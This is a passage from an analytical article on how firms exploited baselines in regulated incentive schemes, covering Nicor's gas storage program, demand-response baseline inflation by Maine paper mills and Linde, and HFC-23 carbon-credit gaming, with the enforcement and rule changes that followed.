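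Nicor's layers went back to 1954. At the end of 1998, it carried about three-quarters of its stored gas at between 19 and 45 cents a unit. A year later, its whole inventory was on the books at $31 million but was worth $203 million, according to *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Fisher et al*, a 2012 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Gas prices soared in 2000, and by the end of that year the gap between the inventory's book value and its market value was about $500 million.

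Under the old rule, any gain from selling this gas went to customers. If Nicor ran down its stock and recorded the sale of a 30-cent unit, customers paid 30 cents. Under the new program, with a market price of $3 and leaving aside the storage credit, Nicor would show a saving of $2.70. It would keep $1.35 of that without having to buy any gas more cheaply, and customers would pay $1.65.

Nicor knew this before it applied for the program. In early 1998, it set up an "Inventory Value Team" to look for ways to capture the value of the cheap old gas for shareholders, and the team recommended a performance-based plan. It urged the company to act quickly because customers were starting to choose their own gas suppliers and Nicor might have to start drawing on the old gas within two or three years. The team thus expected customers to get the whole gain fairly soon without the program, which weakens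 the defense that the program gave them half the gain from gas that would otherwise have stayed in the ground.

In its application, Nicor told the ICC that the program would give it an incentive to lower gas costs. The team had told executives that one advantage of such a plan was that the gain from the old gas was "not explicit". In August 2000, Nicor's controller wrote that the company would "need to be careful to not highlight the LIFO benefit". According to the Illinois Appellate Court, Nicor did not reveal the team's findings when asked how much it stood to profit. The federal court treated whether Nicor had disclosed enough as a disputed question, because its regulatory filings did show the old inventory and changes in it. A regulator reading those filings would still have had to work out what Nicor planned to do with the gas.

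To reach the old layers, Nicor had to shrink its recorded stock, but it also needed full storage fields every winter. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Complaint* of August 2007 against three former officers described how Nicor did both. Three weeks before the program began, Nicor sold 18.8 Bcf of its more expensive gas and agreed to buy it back within months. The sale took the expensive layer off its books. Nicor sold the gas at a loss, and under the old rule customers bore all of that loss.

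Nicor then used deals called "prefills". Another company injected gas into Nicor's fields and gave up the right to take it out again, but it kept legal title until Nicor chose to pay. Nicor had the gas in the ground without having it on its books. By the end of 2001, its recorded stock had fallen from 100 Bcf to less than 60 Bcf, while its fields held about 40 Bcf of unrecorded gas. By deciding at the end of each year how much prefill gas to buy, managers could decide how much old gas to count as sold. The SEC alleged that they used this to hit profit targets. Its figures, in millions of dollars, separate the gain from old gas from the rest of the program's results:

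| | First nine months of 2000 | Last quarter of 2000 | First nine months of 2001 | Last quarter of 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result without the old gas | 15.2 | −19.6 | −26.3 | 36.3 |
| Gain from the old gas | 0.0 | 28.8 | 41.2 | −21.4 |
| Reported result | 15.2 | 9.2 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

Nicor's half came to $12.2 million in 2000 and $14.9 million in 2001. The −21.4 in the last column reflects the same method used in reverse. Nicor was having a good quarter and no longer needed as much old gas, so it bought more than 10 Bcf of prefill gas at the end of December, which raised its recorded costs.

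Nicor later accepted that it had accounted for the prefills and the 1999 sale incorrectly. Its corrections cut its program results by $15.4 million for 2000 and $23.8 million for 2001, more than its reported share in each year.

The SEC's cases all ended in settlements, with no one admitting or denying the allegations. Nicor and its former controller agreed in March 2007 to pay more than $10 million, according to the SEC's *Nicor, Inc. and Jeffrey L. Metz* (2007). The former chief executive, Thomas Fisher, paid $825,000 in 2010, according to a summary by the SEC (2022). In 2012, the federal judge found enough evidence to try the other two officers, former chief financial officer Kathleen Halloran and former treasurer George Behrens, but ruled out fines and bans, leaving only the repayment of profits. The SEC's *Thomas Fisher, et al* (2013) reports that they settled the following May, Halloran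 for $291,076 and Behrens for $152,706, including interest. The SEC had dropped the charges that required it to prove intent or recklessness, so no jury considered the officers' intent.

### The withdrawals of 2001

CUB also claimed that Nicor had raised the benchmark by leaving gas in storage. Its witness James Mierzwa, a consultant on gas purchasing, pointed out that Nicor withdrew only about half as much gas in 2001 as in 2000. He calculated that this had cost customers $155.3 million.

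Mierzwa used the autumn of 2001 to show how the program could set Nicor's interests against its customers'. In September, gas in storage cost $3.35 a dekatherm, while gas bought for immediate use cost $2.77 for November and $3.14 for December. Nicor estimated that buying gas instead of withdrawing it would save about 40 cents a dekatherm. But each dekatherm withdrawn would have lowered the benchmark by the storage credit of about $2.85, and the customers' half of that was $1.42. Mierzwa concluded that customers would have been better off if Nicor had used the stored gas.

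His comparison slightly understates the effect, since customers received only half of the 40 cents. In the formulas above, k is $2.85 and d is minus 40 cents, because buying was cheaper. Each dekatherm that Nicor left in storage therefore raised its reward by about $1.63 and its customers' bill by about $1.23, even though the gas itself cost 40 cents less.

A utility that bought the cheapest gas available would have done the same. The problem was that the credit was much larger than the benefit of using storage at that point, probably because it reflected the price spike of the previous January. If the ICC had fixed the quantity used to calculate the credit in advance, Nicor and its customers would each have gained 20 cents from the cheaper purchase.

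However, very little of the $155 million came from that autumn. Nicor's witness Paul Carpenter, apparently the same economist who had criticised SoCalGas's mechanism for Edison, noted that $142 million came from January 2001 alone, which leaves about $13 million for the other eleven months.

Gas reached $10.94 per million British thermal units (roughly a dekatherm) that January, compared with a normal price of $2 to $3. Buying a unit instead of withdrawing one would have added several dollars to Nicor's costs, so Nicor would have gained only if the credit was even larger. If the credit was anywhere near $2.85, leaving gas in storage hurt both Nicor and its customers. The high price that makes the claim for January large also gave Nicor a reason to use its stored gas. Leaving it in storage would in that case have been an odd way for Nicor to insulate itself against losses, which is what CUB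 argued it was trying to do.

Nicor explained that it had little gas to spare. December 2000 was Chicago's second-coldest December since 1872. Nicor withdrew unusually large amounts in November and December and finished the year with its lowest year-end stock since 1994. Fearing another very cold month, it committed in January to buying large quantities of gas at historically high prices, but January turned out to be warm. Nicor's experts also said that withdrawing as much as CUB wanted would have left so little gas in storage that the company might not have been able to meet demand. CUB based its calculation on withdrawals of 73.8 Bcf from January to April 2001, but Nicor actually withdrew 30.3 Bcf.

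Mierzwa replied that Nicor was partly responsible for the shortage. At the end of October 2000, Nicor had 14.3 Bcf in rented storage, less than half the historical average of 31.8 Bcf. Carpenter said he didn't know why, but that the total stock, including gas in Nicor's own fields, was in line with past years. Mierzwa also objected that Nicor had used storage for other companies' gas and had lent out 8 Bcf in February and March 2001, much as SoCalGas had lent gas before its difficult winter. Nicor's experts answered that it would have had to pay the market price for other companies' gas. That is a fair answer about the stored gas, but it doesn't address the 8 Bcf Nicor lent.

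### The refund and the appeal

In February 2012, Nicor and the ICC's staff agreed on a $64 million refund, covering eight of the eleven issues CUB had raised. In June 2013, the ICC added about $8 million for another storage issue, bringing the total to $72.1 million. The average household would get about $30, spread over a year as a credit on its gas charge, according to the Citizens Utility Board's *Nicor customer refunds beginning this month* (2013). CUB thought Nicor had overcharged customers by about $300 million.

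The ICC awarded nothing for the withdrawals. It wrote that Nicor's intentions were "certainly subject to question" but that there was "no definitive evidence" that the storage part of the program had failed to work as intended. It noted that Nicor had followed the withdrawal percentages in the order approving the program. The Daily Herald's *ICC rules Nicor Gas must pay $72M settlement* reported a Nicor spokeswoman's claim that the ruling affirmed there had been "no improper conduct", but the ICC had not gone that far.

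CUB appealed, and in May 2015 the court upheld the ICC's order. CUB argued that by asking for "definitive" evidence, the ICC had demanded more than the usual civil standard, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. The court did not decide this point because CUB had not raised it clearly when it asked the ICC for a rehearing. To overturn the ICC's findings on the evidence, CUB had to show that the opposite conclusion was clearly evident. Three experts had testified that the weather and the market explained the withdrawals, and the court, without reweighing the evidence itself, held that the ICC was entitled to believe them over Mierzwa.

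### Why the motive was hard to prove

Either protecting a depleted stock or trying to keep the benchmark high would explain Nicor's low withdrawals in early 2001. Investigators had the team's report and the controller's memo for the old inventory, but they found nothing similar for the withdrawals. Scott Lassar, a former federal prosecutor hired by a committee of Nicor's board after the fax, reported that the 2001 withdrawals were well below historical levels but found no evidence that Nicor had improperly tried to manipulate them. He was working for the company's board, though he did identify about $15 million in extra costs that other transactions had imposed on customers.

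Without documents, CUB had to show what Nicor would have done if the benchmark had not depended on its withdrawals. The years 1994–98 were a poor guide because they had no comparable price spike. Nicor's experts instead compared Nicor with the rest of the country, where stocks had followed a similar pattern. That similarity supports the operational explanation, since the rest of the country did not have Nicor's storage credit, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect specific to Nicor.

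January 2003 is a more useful comparison because Nicor had ended the program on the first of that month. Nicor withdrew more gas than in January 2001 despite starting with a smaller stock, which is consistent with the credit having held withdrawals back. But the difference over January to April was modest, with 35.9 Bcf withdrawn in 2003 and 30.3 Bcf in 2001. Carpenter calculated that using the 2003 pattern would reduce CUB's claim from $155 million to $17 million. One winter with different weather is weak evidence, but it suggests that any effect was far smaller than CUB claimed.

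The court also relied on testimony that Nicor did not need to change its withdrawals to reach the cheap old gas, because it had the prefills. This is a good answer to Mierzwa's suggestion that Nicor had run down its stock to expose the old layers, but it has no bearing on whether Nicor held gas back to raise the benchmark. Without prefills, Nicor would have had to shrink its stock to expose the old layers, which conflicted with withdrawing less to raise the benchmark. The prefills kept new gas off its books, so Nicor could expose the old layers and still withdraw less.

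Nicor has gone back to passing on the cost of gas without a markup, according to its *pricing and rate plans*. It no longer has a benchmark it could raise by holding gas back, but it also no longer shares in the savings when it buys gas cheaply.

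## Electricity users paid for reductions from their own past consumption

Nicor's storage credit used withdrawal percentages from 1994–98, mostly before the company began planning its program, so Nicor had little chance to change them. Electricity "demand response" programs often base a user's benchmark on consumption after the user has signed up, so the user can change it.

Demand response means using less electricity than normal because the price is high or because someone is paying for the reduction. A grid operator balances supply and demand in a region and runs its wholesale power market. On a hot afternoon, it can pay a power station to produce another 10 megawatts (MW) or pay factories to use 10 MW less. A meter measures what a factory used, but not what it would have used without the payment. The grid operator therefore estimates the factory's normal use, called the baseline, from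 its earlier consumption and pays for the difference between the baseline and the meter reading.

### How five days can earn months of payments

Suppose a factory normally draws 10 MW from the grid and joins a program that runs for 11 hours each weekday. The grid operator sets the baseline from the first five weekdays. On those days the factory draws 14 MW during program hours, which adds 44 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. At $60 per MWh, the extra power costs $2,640 a day, or $13,200 over the five days.

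The factory then goes back to 10 MW and offers a 4 MW reduction every weekday. The grid operator pays it $2,640 a day, so it recovers its costs in a week. If the baseline stays at 14 MW for 26 weeks, the factory collects $343,200, a profit of $330,000, even though it has used more electricity than it would have without the program.

More generally, let n be the number of baseline days and c the extra cost per MWh on those days. Let m be the number of paid days and p the payment per MWh. Raising the baseline is profitable if

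m × p > n × c

In the example, m is 130 and n is 5. A factory with its own generator can do even better by generating less and buying more from the grid, because the fuel it saves reduces c.

The baseline stays at 14 MW only if the grid operator leaves the paid days out of later calculations. Counting those days would penalise an honest factory for taking part. If it cut its use from 10 MW to 6 MW on every hot day, its baseline would drift down towards 6 MW and its payments would disappear. But leaving those days out lets a factory with an inflated baseline keep it by taking part every day.

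### Two paper mills in Maine

ISO New England, the grid operator for six states, had a rule like this in the Day-Ahead Load Response Program it started in June 2005. It set a new participant's baseline from five business days of meter readings, then updated it daily, except on days when it had accepted the participant's offer. Participants could ask for as little as $50 per MWh. In 2007 the market price during program hours was nearly always higher, so ISO New England accepted almost every $50 offer and paid the market price.

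In mid-2007 Richard Silkman, who ran a consultancy called Competitive Energy Services, brought the program to Rumford Paper Company. Rumford's mill used about 95 MW and got most of it from its own generator. The baseline counted only power from the grid, so Rumford could raise its baseline without making more paper.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale power markets, described what happened next in its *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the consultancy. On five business days in late July, Rumford turned its generator down by 30 to 40 MW shortly before 7 a.m. and back up at 6 p.m. Its purchases from the grid rose to 30 to 45 MW during those hours and fell to 5 to 10 MW afterwards. Silkman and Rumford expected the extra power to cost about $120,000, and Silkman told the mill it could earn this back within a week.

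The mill then went back to running its generator as usual and offered a reduction almost every weekday at the $50 minimum. ISO New England paid $36,193 for the first day. Rumford kept 85% of the payments, so four days at that rate would have covered its initial outlay of $120,000. By early February 2008 the payments had reached $3.34 million, which came from other electricity users in New England. Rumford received $2.84 million, about 24 times its outlay. The consultancy received $166,841, and the rest went to Constellation NewEnergy, which had enrolled the mill.

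Lincoln Paper and Tissue, another Maine mill, did much the same on a smaller scale, according to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013). On its five baseline days, the mill cut a small generator's output by 3 MW during program hours, which raised its grid use from about 16 MW to 19 MW and cost about $10,000. It received $379,016 over the following six months. Its baseline did fall from 19.39 MW to 17.73 MW, because ISO New England did not accept its offers on seven days. On five of those days, Lincoln had missed the deadline.

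In a January 2008 presentation, ISO New England told participants that some of them had learned to profit from inflated baselines. The next month it raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per MWh and tied it to fuel prices. Offers would be accepted less often, and each time one wasn't, a new meter reading would enter the baseline. Silkman forwarded the presentation to Rumford's managers and pointed out this effect. ISO New England last accepted an offer from Lincoln on 7 February.

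### What the mills and the consultants argued

Hardly anyone disputed what the mills had done with their generators. The dispute was about whether it was fraud.

The consultancy argued that Rumford had no "normal" level of grid use, because its purchases and sales of power varied from hour to hour, and that no rule specified how to run a generator during the baseline days. It also blamed the program's design, arguing that the baseline would have adjusted by itself if the minimum offer had followed market prices. FERC's staff accepted that offering the minimum price every day would not have been manipulation on its own. But FERC found that the baseline rule was straightforward and required a mill only to operate as it routinely would, and that a weakness in the program did not excuse exploiting it.

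The consultancy also pointed out that ISO New England had told Rumford to restore its July baseline after a generator breakdown in November 2007. FERC found that ISO New England had not known how Rumford set that baseline, which weakens this defence. The consultancy said Silkman had explained the plan to Constellation at least three times, but FERC's staff found no credible evidence of this.

Lincoln called its generator "pre-existing" demand response. It argued that the generator was already reducing the mill's use of the grid, so turning it off showed how much power the mill would otherwise have needed. But the program was meant to pay for reductions, and paying a mill for a generator it already ran would not have given New England any additional relief. This is unfair to a mill that has run a generator for years, because it gets nothing while a mill that starts one for the first time gets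 paid for relieving the grid by the same amount. Lincoln also said the generator was too unreliable to count as part of its normal operations. FERC's staff replied that it had broken down only five times between April 2006 and July 2007, excluding planned work and periods when the mill was down.

Cold weather and a depleted stock could explain Nicor's low withdrawals, but nothing comparable explains why both mills cut their generators only in the hours that counted towards the baseline. Rumford agreed in its settlement that Silkman's plan was based on reducing generation while ISO New England measured the baseline, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). A Lincoln witness testified that the mill would probably not have cut its generator if it had not been joining the program. Both cases are therefore manipulation, not just influence. It is harder to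 say whether they were also legally fraud, and the settlements left that open. Rumford's senior managers had repeatedly asked the consultants whether the plan was legitimate and had been assured that it was.

### How the cases ended

| Respondent | Received from the program | Penalty FERC set or approved in 2013 | Final outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rumford | $2,836,419 | $10 million | Settled in 2013 for $3,036,419 in total |
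| Lincoln | $379,016 | $5 million | Settled in 2016 for claims in its bankruptcy |
| Competitive Energy Services | $166,841 | $7.5 million | Settled in 2020 for a $708,159 penalty plus the $166,841 |
| Richard Silkman | – | $1.25 million | Settled in 2020 for a $600,000 penalty |

Rumford and its parent company were bankrupt, so FERC accepted about $3 million instead of the full $12.8 million. The mill returned everything it had received and paid only $200,000 more. Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud.

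Lincoln refused to pay, and FERC sued in December 2013. The mill filed for bankruptcy in 2015 while its motion to dismiss was pending. The court denied the motion in April 2016, and the two sides settled two months later, again without an admission of fraud. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) gave the agency a claim for the $379,016 and a lower-ranking claim for the $5 million penalty. FERC acknowledged that it did not know how much of either amount the mill would pay.

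The consultants were the last to settle. After FERC fined them in 2013, their spokesman told the Portland Press Herald that they had not yet had a fair hearing or a chance to cross-examine witnesses. They settled seven years later without admitting or denying a violation. The penalties in FERC's list of enforcement cases and the consultancy's repayment total $1,475,000. Silkman and the firm could pay this over seven years, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020).

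### Baselines around Philadelphia

ISO New England's market monitor detected the Maine cases. *Money for Nothing* (Chen and Kleit, 2016) looked for signs that the problem was more widespread by studying 71 electricity users in the Philadelphia area, including colleges, hospitals and businesses, from January 2010 to August 2011.

The grid operator there, PJM, used a different baseline rule. For each hour of a weekday, it took a user's consumption at that hour on the five most recent weekdays when the user had not taken part, going back no more than 45 days. It then dropped the lowest figure and averaged the other four. This rule produces a high baseline even if nobody tries to exploit it. If a factory used 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 MW on the five days, its average was 10 MW but its baseline is 10.5 MW, so on an average day it appears to have saved 0.5 MW.

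Chen and Kleit had each user's baseline and actual consumption only for hours in which PJM had accepted an offer. They had no readings for the other days, so they could not see whether anyone had used extra power to raise a baseline. They also could not measure what users would have consumed without the program, so they had to infer it from the weather and electricity use across the area.

They report that baselines rose by an average of 15% over the period, while the area's peak demand rose by only 1–2%. These users may have had their own reasons for needing more power, and many small users left the program during the first winter, which would raise a simple average of the remaining baselines. The 15% rise therefore does not mean that baselines were 15% above true demand.

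Baselines seem to rise as users gain experience. Across all users, each additional 1,000 hours of participation went with a baseline about 9 MW higher. When Chen and Kleit compared each user only with itself at other times, the increase was about 0.9 MW. Most of the 9 MW therefore reflects differences between users, probably because large users took part more often. The 0.9 MW estimate is more reliable and still statistically significant.

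Chen and Kleit's best test of manipulation uses changes in the weather. Suppose a heat wave ends after four days. A user that did not take part during the heat has a baseline raised by heavy air-conditioning, but it needs less power on the cooler fifth day, so it can collect a payment without doing anything. The market price has usually fallen too, so a user that was responding to high prices would have offered reductions during the heat wave and stayed out on the fifth day.

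New participants did tend to stay out on such days, but experienced ones were more likely to take part. In Chen and Kleit's main estimate, the effect of a drop in temperature turned from negative to positive after about 500 hours, or roughly 40 days, of participation. This estimate of how long the learning took depends heavily on the model. The coefficients they report from two other models also imply a turn from negative to positive, but after only 12 to 14 hours, about a single day.

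One would expect this pattern if users were learning to exploit the baseline, but it does not establish that they intended to. An experienced building manager may have found that it is easier to turn down the air-conditioning on a mild day than in a heat wave. Chen and Kleit acknowledge that experience may also make users better at saving power, and that intent is hard to judge when the change in consumption is small. Their results are good evidence that the baseline rule overpaid some users, but weaker evidence about why this happened.

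They also describe a way to profit without wasting any power. A shipyard makes steel on Mondays and Tuesdays, using 100 MW, and assembles ships from Wednesday to Friday, using 60 MW. If it offers a 40 MW reduction only on the last three days, its baseline comes from its power use on Monday and Tuesday. It then gets paid every week for following its normal schedule.

### Linde's seven high days and 38 low days

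Linde, an industrial gas company, did something similar at a plant in northwest Indiana that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. The plant can use up to 330 MW. From August 2017 to July 2022 it took part in a demand response program run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), the grid operator for much of the central United States. A local utility, Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO), submitted Linde's offers and kept part of the revenue.

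MISO calculated the baseline from the days in the previous 45 on which it had not accepted an offer. Linde worked out that seven days of high use, covering both weekdays and a weekend, would set its baseline for the next 38 days, and it planned its production accordingly. Between December 2019 and February 2022, its periods of high use averaged 6.5 days and its periods of low use averaged 41 days.

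Suppose the plant used 300 MW for seven days and 250 MW for 38. Its average use would be about 258 MW, but its baseline would be 300 MW. MISO would pay for a 50 MW reduction on each of the 38 days, although Linde had planned all along to use 250 MW. Linde made its offers in the morning and learned in the afternoon whether MISO had accepted them, but it ran the plant the same way in either case.

In 2020 Linde began running some equipment solely to use more electricity and raise its baseline, and it released the gases produced into the air. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) records that Linde called this its "enhanced" strategy. The settlement covers both this deliberate inflation of the baseline and the payments Linde collected throughout the five years for production levels it had already planned. FERC did not say how much of the money came from each practice.

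FERC's enforcement staff based the violation on the first practice. MISO's rules require a seller to respond when MISO tells it to change its output, and Linde did not reduce its use below the level it had already planned. Unlike the charges against the paper mills, this charge did not require FERC to prove fraud, and it would have applied even if Linde had never wasted any power.

Linde agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty. NIPSCO agreed to return $7.7 million, which brought the total to $66.7 million. Both companies accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations. NIPSCO had passed its share of the program's costs on to its customers, so the settlement required it to arrange refunds for them.

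### Newer rules for baselines, offers and tests

The 45-day limit at PJM and MISO improved on New England's old rule, under which a baseline could last indefinitely. A participant must either sit out for a few days to refresh the baseline or lose the high readings. Linde's case suggests the limit is not enough. With n at 7 and m at 38, inflating the baseline is profitable unless the extra power costs more than five times as much per MWh as the program pays.

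A limit on consecutive offers would reduce m directly. If the cost and the payment per MWh were equal, the limit would remove the profit only if it allowed no more paid days than baseline days. Even then, a factory could still profit by using extra power when it was cheap and offering its reductions when prices were high. The limit would also keep honest participants out of the market half the time.

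Higher minimum offers, like the one ISO New England introduced in 2008, work less directly. Offers are accepted less often, so more ordinary days enter the baseline. But a factory that could cut its use cheaply cannot offer to do so when prices are moderate. ISO New England's program expired in 2012, and FERC has since approved different rules for demand response there.

MISO's independent market monitor asked for minimum offers in October 2023, two months after Big River Steel and the utility that sponsored it, Entergy Arkansas, agreed to return about $21 million from the same kind of program. The mill also agreed to pay a $6 million penalty. RTO Insider's *IMM Presses MISO for New Rules After DR Market Gaming* (2023) reports that the monitor also wanted participants to attest to how much electricity they expected to use. An attestation would give investigators a written statement to compare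 with a company's production plans, though it would not stop the company from wasting power to raise its baseline. The Citizens Utility Board lacked this kind of evidence for Nicor's withdrawals.

In March 2025 MISO proposed new participation rules to deter manipulation and fraud. Utility Dive reported that the proposal followed four FERC enforcement cases, including those against Big River Steel and Linde. MISO also proposed stricter tests, which RTO Insider describes as requiring real-world reductions. FERC accepted them on 17 November 2025. A participant must show each year that it can reduce its demand, either through a "real power test" or by having followed MISO's instructions the year before. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts MISO's Revised Demand Resource Real Power Testing Requirements* (2025), the changes made it harder to get a waiver from the test. They also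 tightened the test for participants with a "firm service level", who promise to reduce their use to a set level rather than by a set amount. Otherwise, a factory already below its promised level could appear to comply without doing anything.

Whether a test catches an inflated baseline depends on the level from which it measures the reduction. Rumford could have passed a test measured against its July baseline just by running its generator as usual. It would have had much more trouble if ISO New England had told it to cut 20 MW and compared Rumford's electricity use just before and just after the instruction.

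FERC (2026) then approved broader changes to MISO's demand response rules over one commissioner's dissent. In the dissent published by FERC, the commissioner supported reform in general but wanted to send this proposal back because of well-supported concerns that it would disproportionately hurt legitimate participants. A commissioner who voted for the changes shared some of that worry and urged MISO to keep working on the obstacles to using these participants.

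## Carbon credits for destroying a waste gas that factories could produce more of

Factories making the refrigerant HCFC-22 could raise their baseline and profit from it on the same day, whereas the paper mills in Maine had to waste power for five days before their higher baselines earned them anything. Producing HCFC-22 creates a waste gas, HFC-23, which factories usually vent unless a law or a payment gives them a reason not to. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. UN carbon markets paid factories to burn the gas. The baseline was the amount they would otherwise have vented, which was the HFC-23 they had just produced, up to a limit.

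The larger of these markets, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), let industrialised countries count emission cuts in developing countries towards their own targets. A project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the air. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that 19 HFC-23 projects had earned 540 million credits by July 2015, about a third of all credits the CDM had issued.

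### From waste gas to credits

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22 and 30 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste, a rate of 3%. Burning the waste earns 11,700 credits a tonne, or 351,000 credits, worth $3.51 million at $10 each. In 2005 the UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat, put the cost of burning at less than 50 cents per credit, or less than $175,500 in total. Öko-Institut, a German research institute, assumed that HCFC-22 cost $1.70 a kilogram to make, or $1.7 million for the 1,000 tonnes, so the factory could give the refrigerant away and still make a profit.

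The factory could also adjust its process to produce less waste gas and more HCFC-22. If each tonne of waste avoided became a tonne of HCFC-22, the factory could sell that tonne for $1,500 to $2,000. Burning a tonne of waste for credits earned at least $111,000 after costs, more than 50 times as much.

China, which had most of the projects, taxed the credit revenue at 65%. At $10 a credit, that still left a factory with about $35,000 for each tonne of waste gas it burned, though the credits would no longer have covered the whole cost of making the HCFC-22. But the price peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

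### Two ceilings on the baseline

The CDM's experts saw early on that factories might produce extra waste to earn credits. AM0001, the CDM's rulebook for these projects, therefore set two ceilings from its third version onward. The UNFCCC methodologies panel described them in its 2010 *Note on AM0001*. The creditable waste rate could not exceed 3% or the factory's lowest annual rate in 2000–2004, whichever was lower. The creditable output of HCFC-22 could not exceed the factory's highest annual output in those years.

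Call the factory's actual output q and its actual waste rate w, and call the two ceilings Q and W. Leaving aside any waste it sells or vents, the rule in the UNFCCC's *Accounting eligible HFC-23* credits the smallest of three amounts:

w × q, W × q and W × Q

A factory above its waste ceiling gains nothing by producing more waste per tonne. But a factory that could run at a waste rate of 1.1%, with a ceiling of 1.6%, earns more by letting the rate rise to 1.6%. A factory below its output ceiling also earns more by making more HCFC-22, whether or not anyone needs it.

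Factories also had some opportunity to manipulate the baseline years used to set the ceilings. Munnings and colleagues point out that the program became public in 2003, while the baseline years ran until the end of 2004, and they cite earlier evidence that factories raised their output or waste rates during this period. One year of high output was enough to raise the output ceiling, which was based on the highest year, but one wasteful year could not raise the waste ceiling, which was based on the lowest. The CDM excluded factories that had not operated for at least three of the baseline years, so nobody could profit by building a new one.

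### What factories did when the credits ran out

Once a factory reached the output ceiling, it earned no credits for burning more waste gas until the next crediting year, so it had no reason to keep its waste rate high. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits.

CDM Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request from a campaign group to the UN, gives similar evidence for individual factories, drawn from 19 projects and 163 monitoring reports. Two factories could not earn credits for a whole reporting period, and both had waste rates well below their ceilings during that time. One of them, Changshu Haike in China, had an average waste rate of 1.1% from December 2008 to April 2009. Its lowest annual rate before the CDM was 1.64%, and its rate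 was above its ceiling when it could earn credits. The UNFCCC's panel confirmed the 1.1% and noted that the factory's output was in its usual range at the time, so a change in production probably doesn't explain the drop.

Two factories are a small sample, but most of the others also behaved as if the ceilings mattered. Eleven ran at or just above their waste ceilings while earning credits, although most factories' rates had varied much more in 2000–2004. Better process control might explain why the rates became steadier, but not why they settled at the ceiling. Another factory started below its ceiling but stayed above it in every later report. Three more moved above and below theirs, which suggests that not every operator was trying to maximise its credits.

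Output followed the crediting calendar too. The factory known as project 767 made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its ceiling, then cut production, and shut down in April 2008. It restarted on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. Weak demand could explain the shutdown but is less likely to explain the restart date. The UNFCCC's panel counted twelve factories that stopped at their output ceilings, six that went over and two that stayed below. Munnings and colleagues used a stricter test, a fall in monthly output to less than a quarter of the average, and only two of the twelve factories they studied met it. Schneider's conclusion that CDM rules mainly determined output therefore seems better supported for some factories than for others.

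### Did the CDM issue too many credits overall?

Extra waste does not necessarily mean that the CDM issued too many credits in total. The ceilings stayed fixed while demand for HCFC-22 grew, so some factories burned gas they would otherwise have vented and got no credit for it. Munnings and colleagues compared the credits for twelve projects in 2006–2013 with forecasts of what the factories would have emitted without the CDM. In their middle forecast, the factories received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted without the CDM, but this was almost offset by 5,941 tonnes that they would have emitted and received no credits for.

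The result depends heavily on the growth forecast. The factories received credits for about 41,500 tonnes, which was a net 8,000 tonnes too much under the low forecast and 34,000 tonnes too little under the high one. The high forecast is probably too favorable to the CDM because it applies the growth expected across all developing countries to existing factories, although new factories would have accounted for some of it. The middle forecast is based on one expert's view of how fast a single factory could grow. Even if right, it is consistent with Schneider's findings, because a factory could have raised its waste rate to earn credits and also burned some gas without earning credits for it.

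### Two Russian sites that dropped the ceilings

Two Russian chemical sites, KCKK Polymer and HaloPolymer Perm, allow a before-and-after comparison. They earned credits for burning HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even stronger greenhouse gas used in electrical equipment. The credits came from Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's second credit market, which covered projects in countries with their own emission targets.

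*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015), drawing on a companion study by Kollmuss and Schneider, reports that two of the three projects at these sites used the CDM's safeguards in 2008 and 2009. In June 2011 the two projects abandoned the safeguards, with effect from January 2010. It was too late to produce more waste in 2010, but waste of both gases jumped in the second quarter of 2011, far above anything in the sites' history or forecasts, and stayed high. The third project, for SF6 at Perm, never had such safeguards, and waste there rose above historical levels when the project began.

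Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, which growing sales cannot explain. Worn equipment might raise the waste rate at one site, but it is very unlikely to have raised the rates of both gases at both sites just as extra waste became profitable. Kollmuss and colleagues report that 28 to 33 million credits, or 66–79% of those for the periods without safeguards, were excess. On those figures, the sites received roughly three to five times as many credits as they should have.

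Some of the reported increase may not have been real. In some periods the projects reported burning more HFC-23 than they had produced, and from 2012 one of them stopped reporting how much it produced. The two SF6 projects claimed to destroy 93 to 199 tonnes a year, while Russia's official inventory had shown emissions of only 28 to 53 tonnes a year before they started. The auditor, Bureau Veritas, neither objected to the incentive to produce more waste nor caught the inconsistent HFC-23 figures. Bad data would make it harder to tell how much extra gas the sites produced, but it would not justify the credits.

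Kollmuss told reporters that researchers could not prove fraud, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the findings.

### Lower ceilings and a European ban

The CDM's defenders included the World Bank, which had contracted to buy credits for about 130 million tonnes from two Chinese projects. Eco-Business's *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants* valued the credits at about €1.76 billion. CDM Watch complained that the bank had dismissed the allegations before the UN finished investigating them.

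The UNFCCC's panel replied that factories had a reason to reduce waste, because a lower waste rate saves fluorine. That saving is real but tiny compared with the value of the credits. The panel acknowledged that the waste ceiling made no allowance for improving technology, and that the credits gave operators a strong reason to keep old factories running. It also acknowledged that factories with credits might take business from newer ones that produced less waste. The CDM's Executive Board suspended the methodology in 2010, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011).

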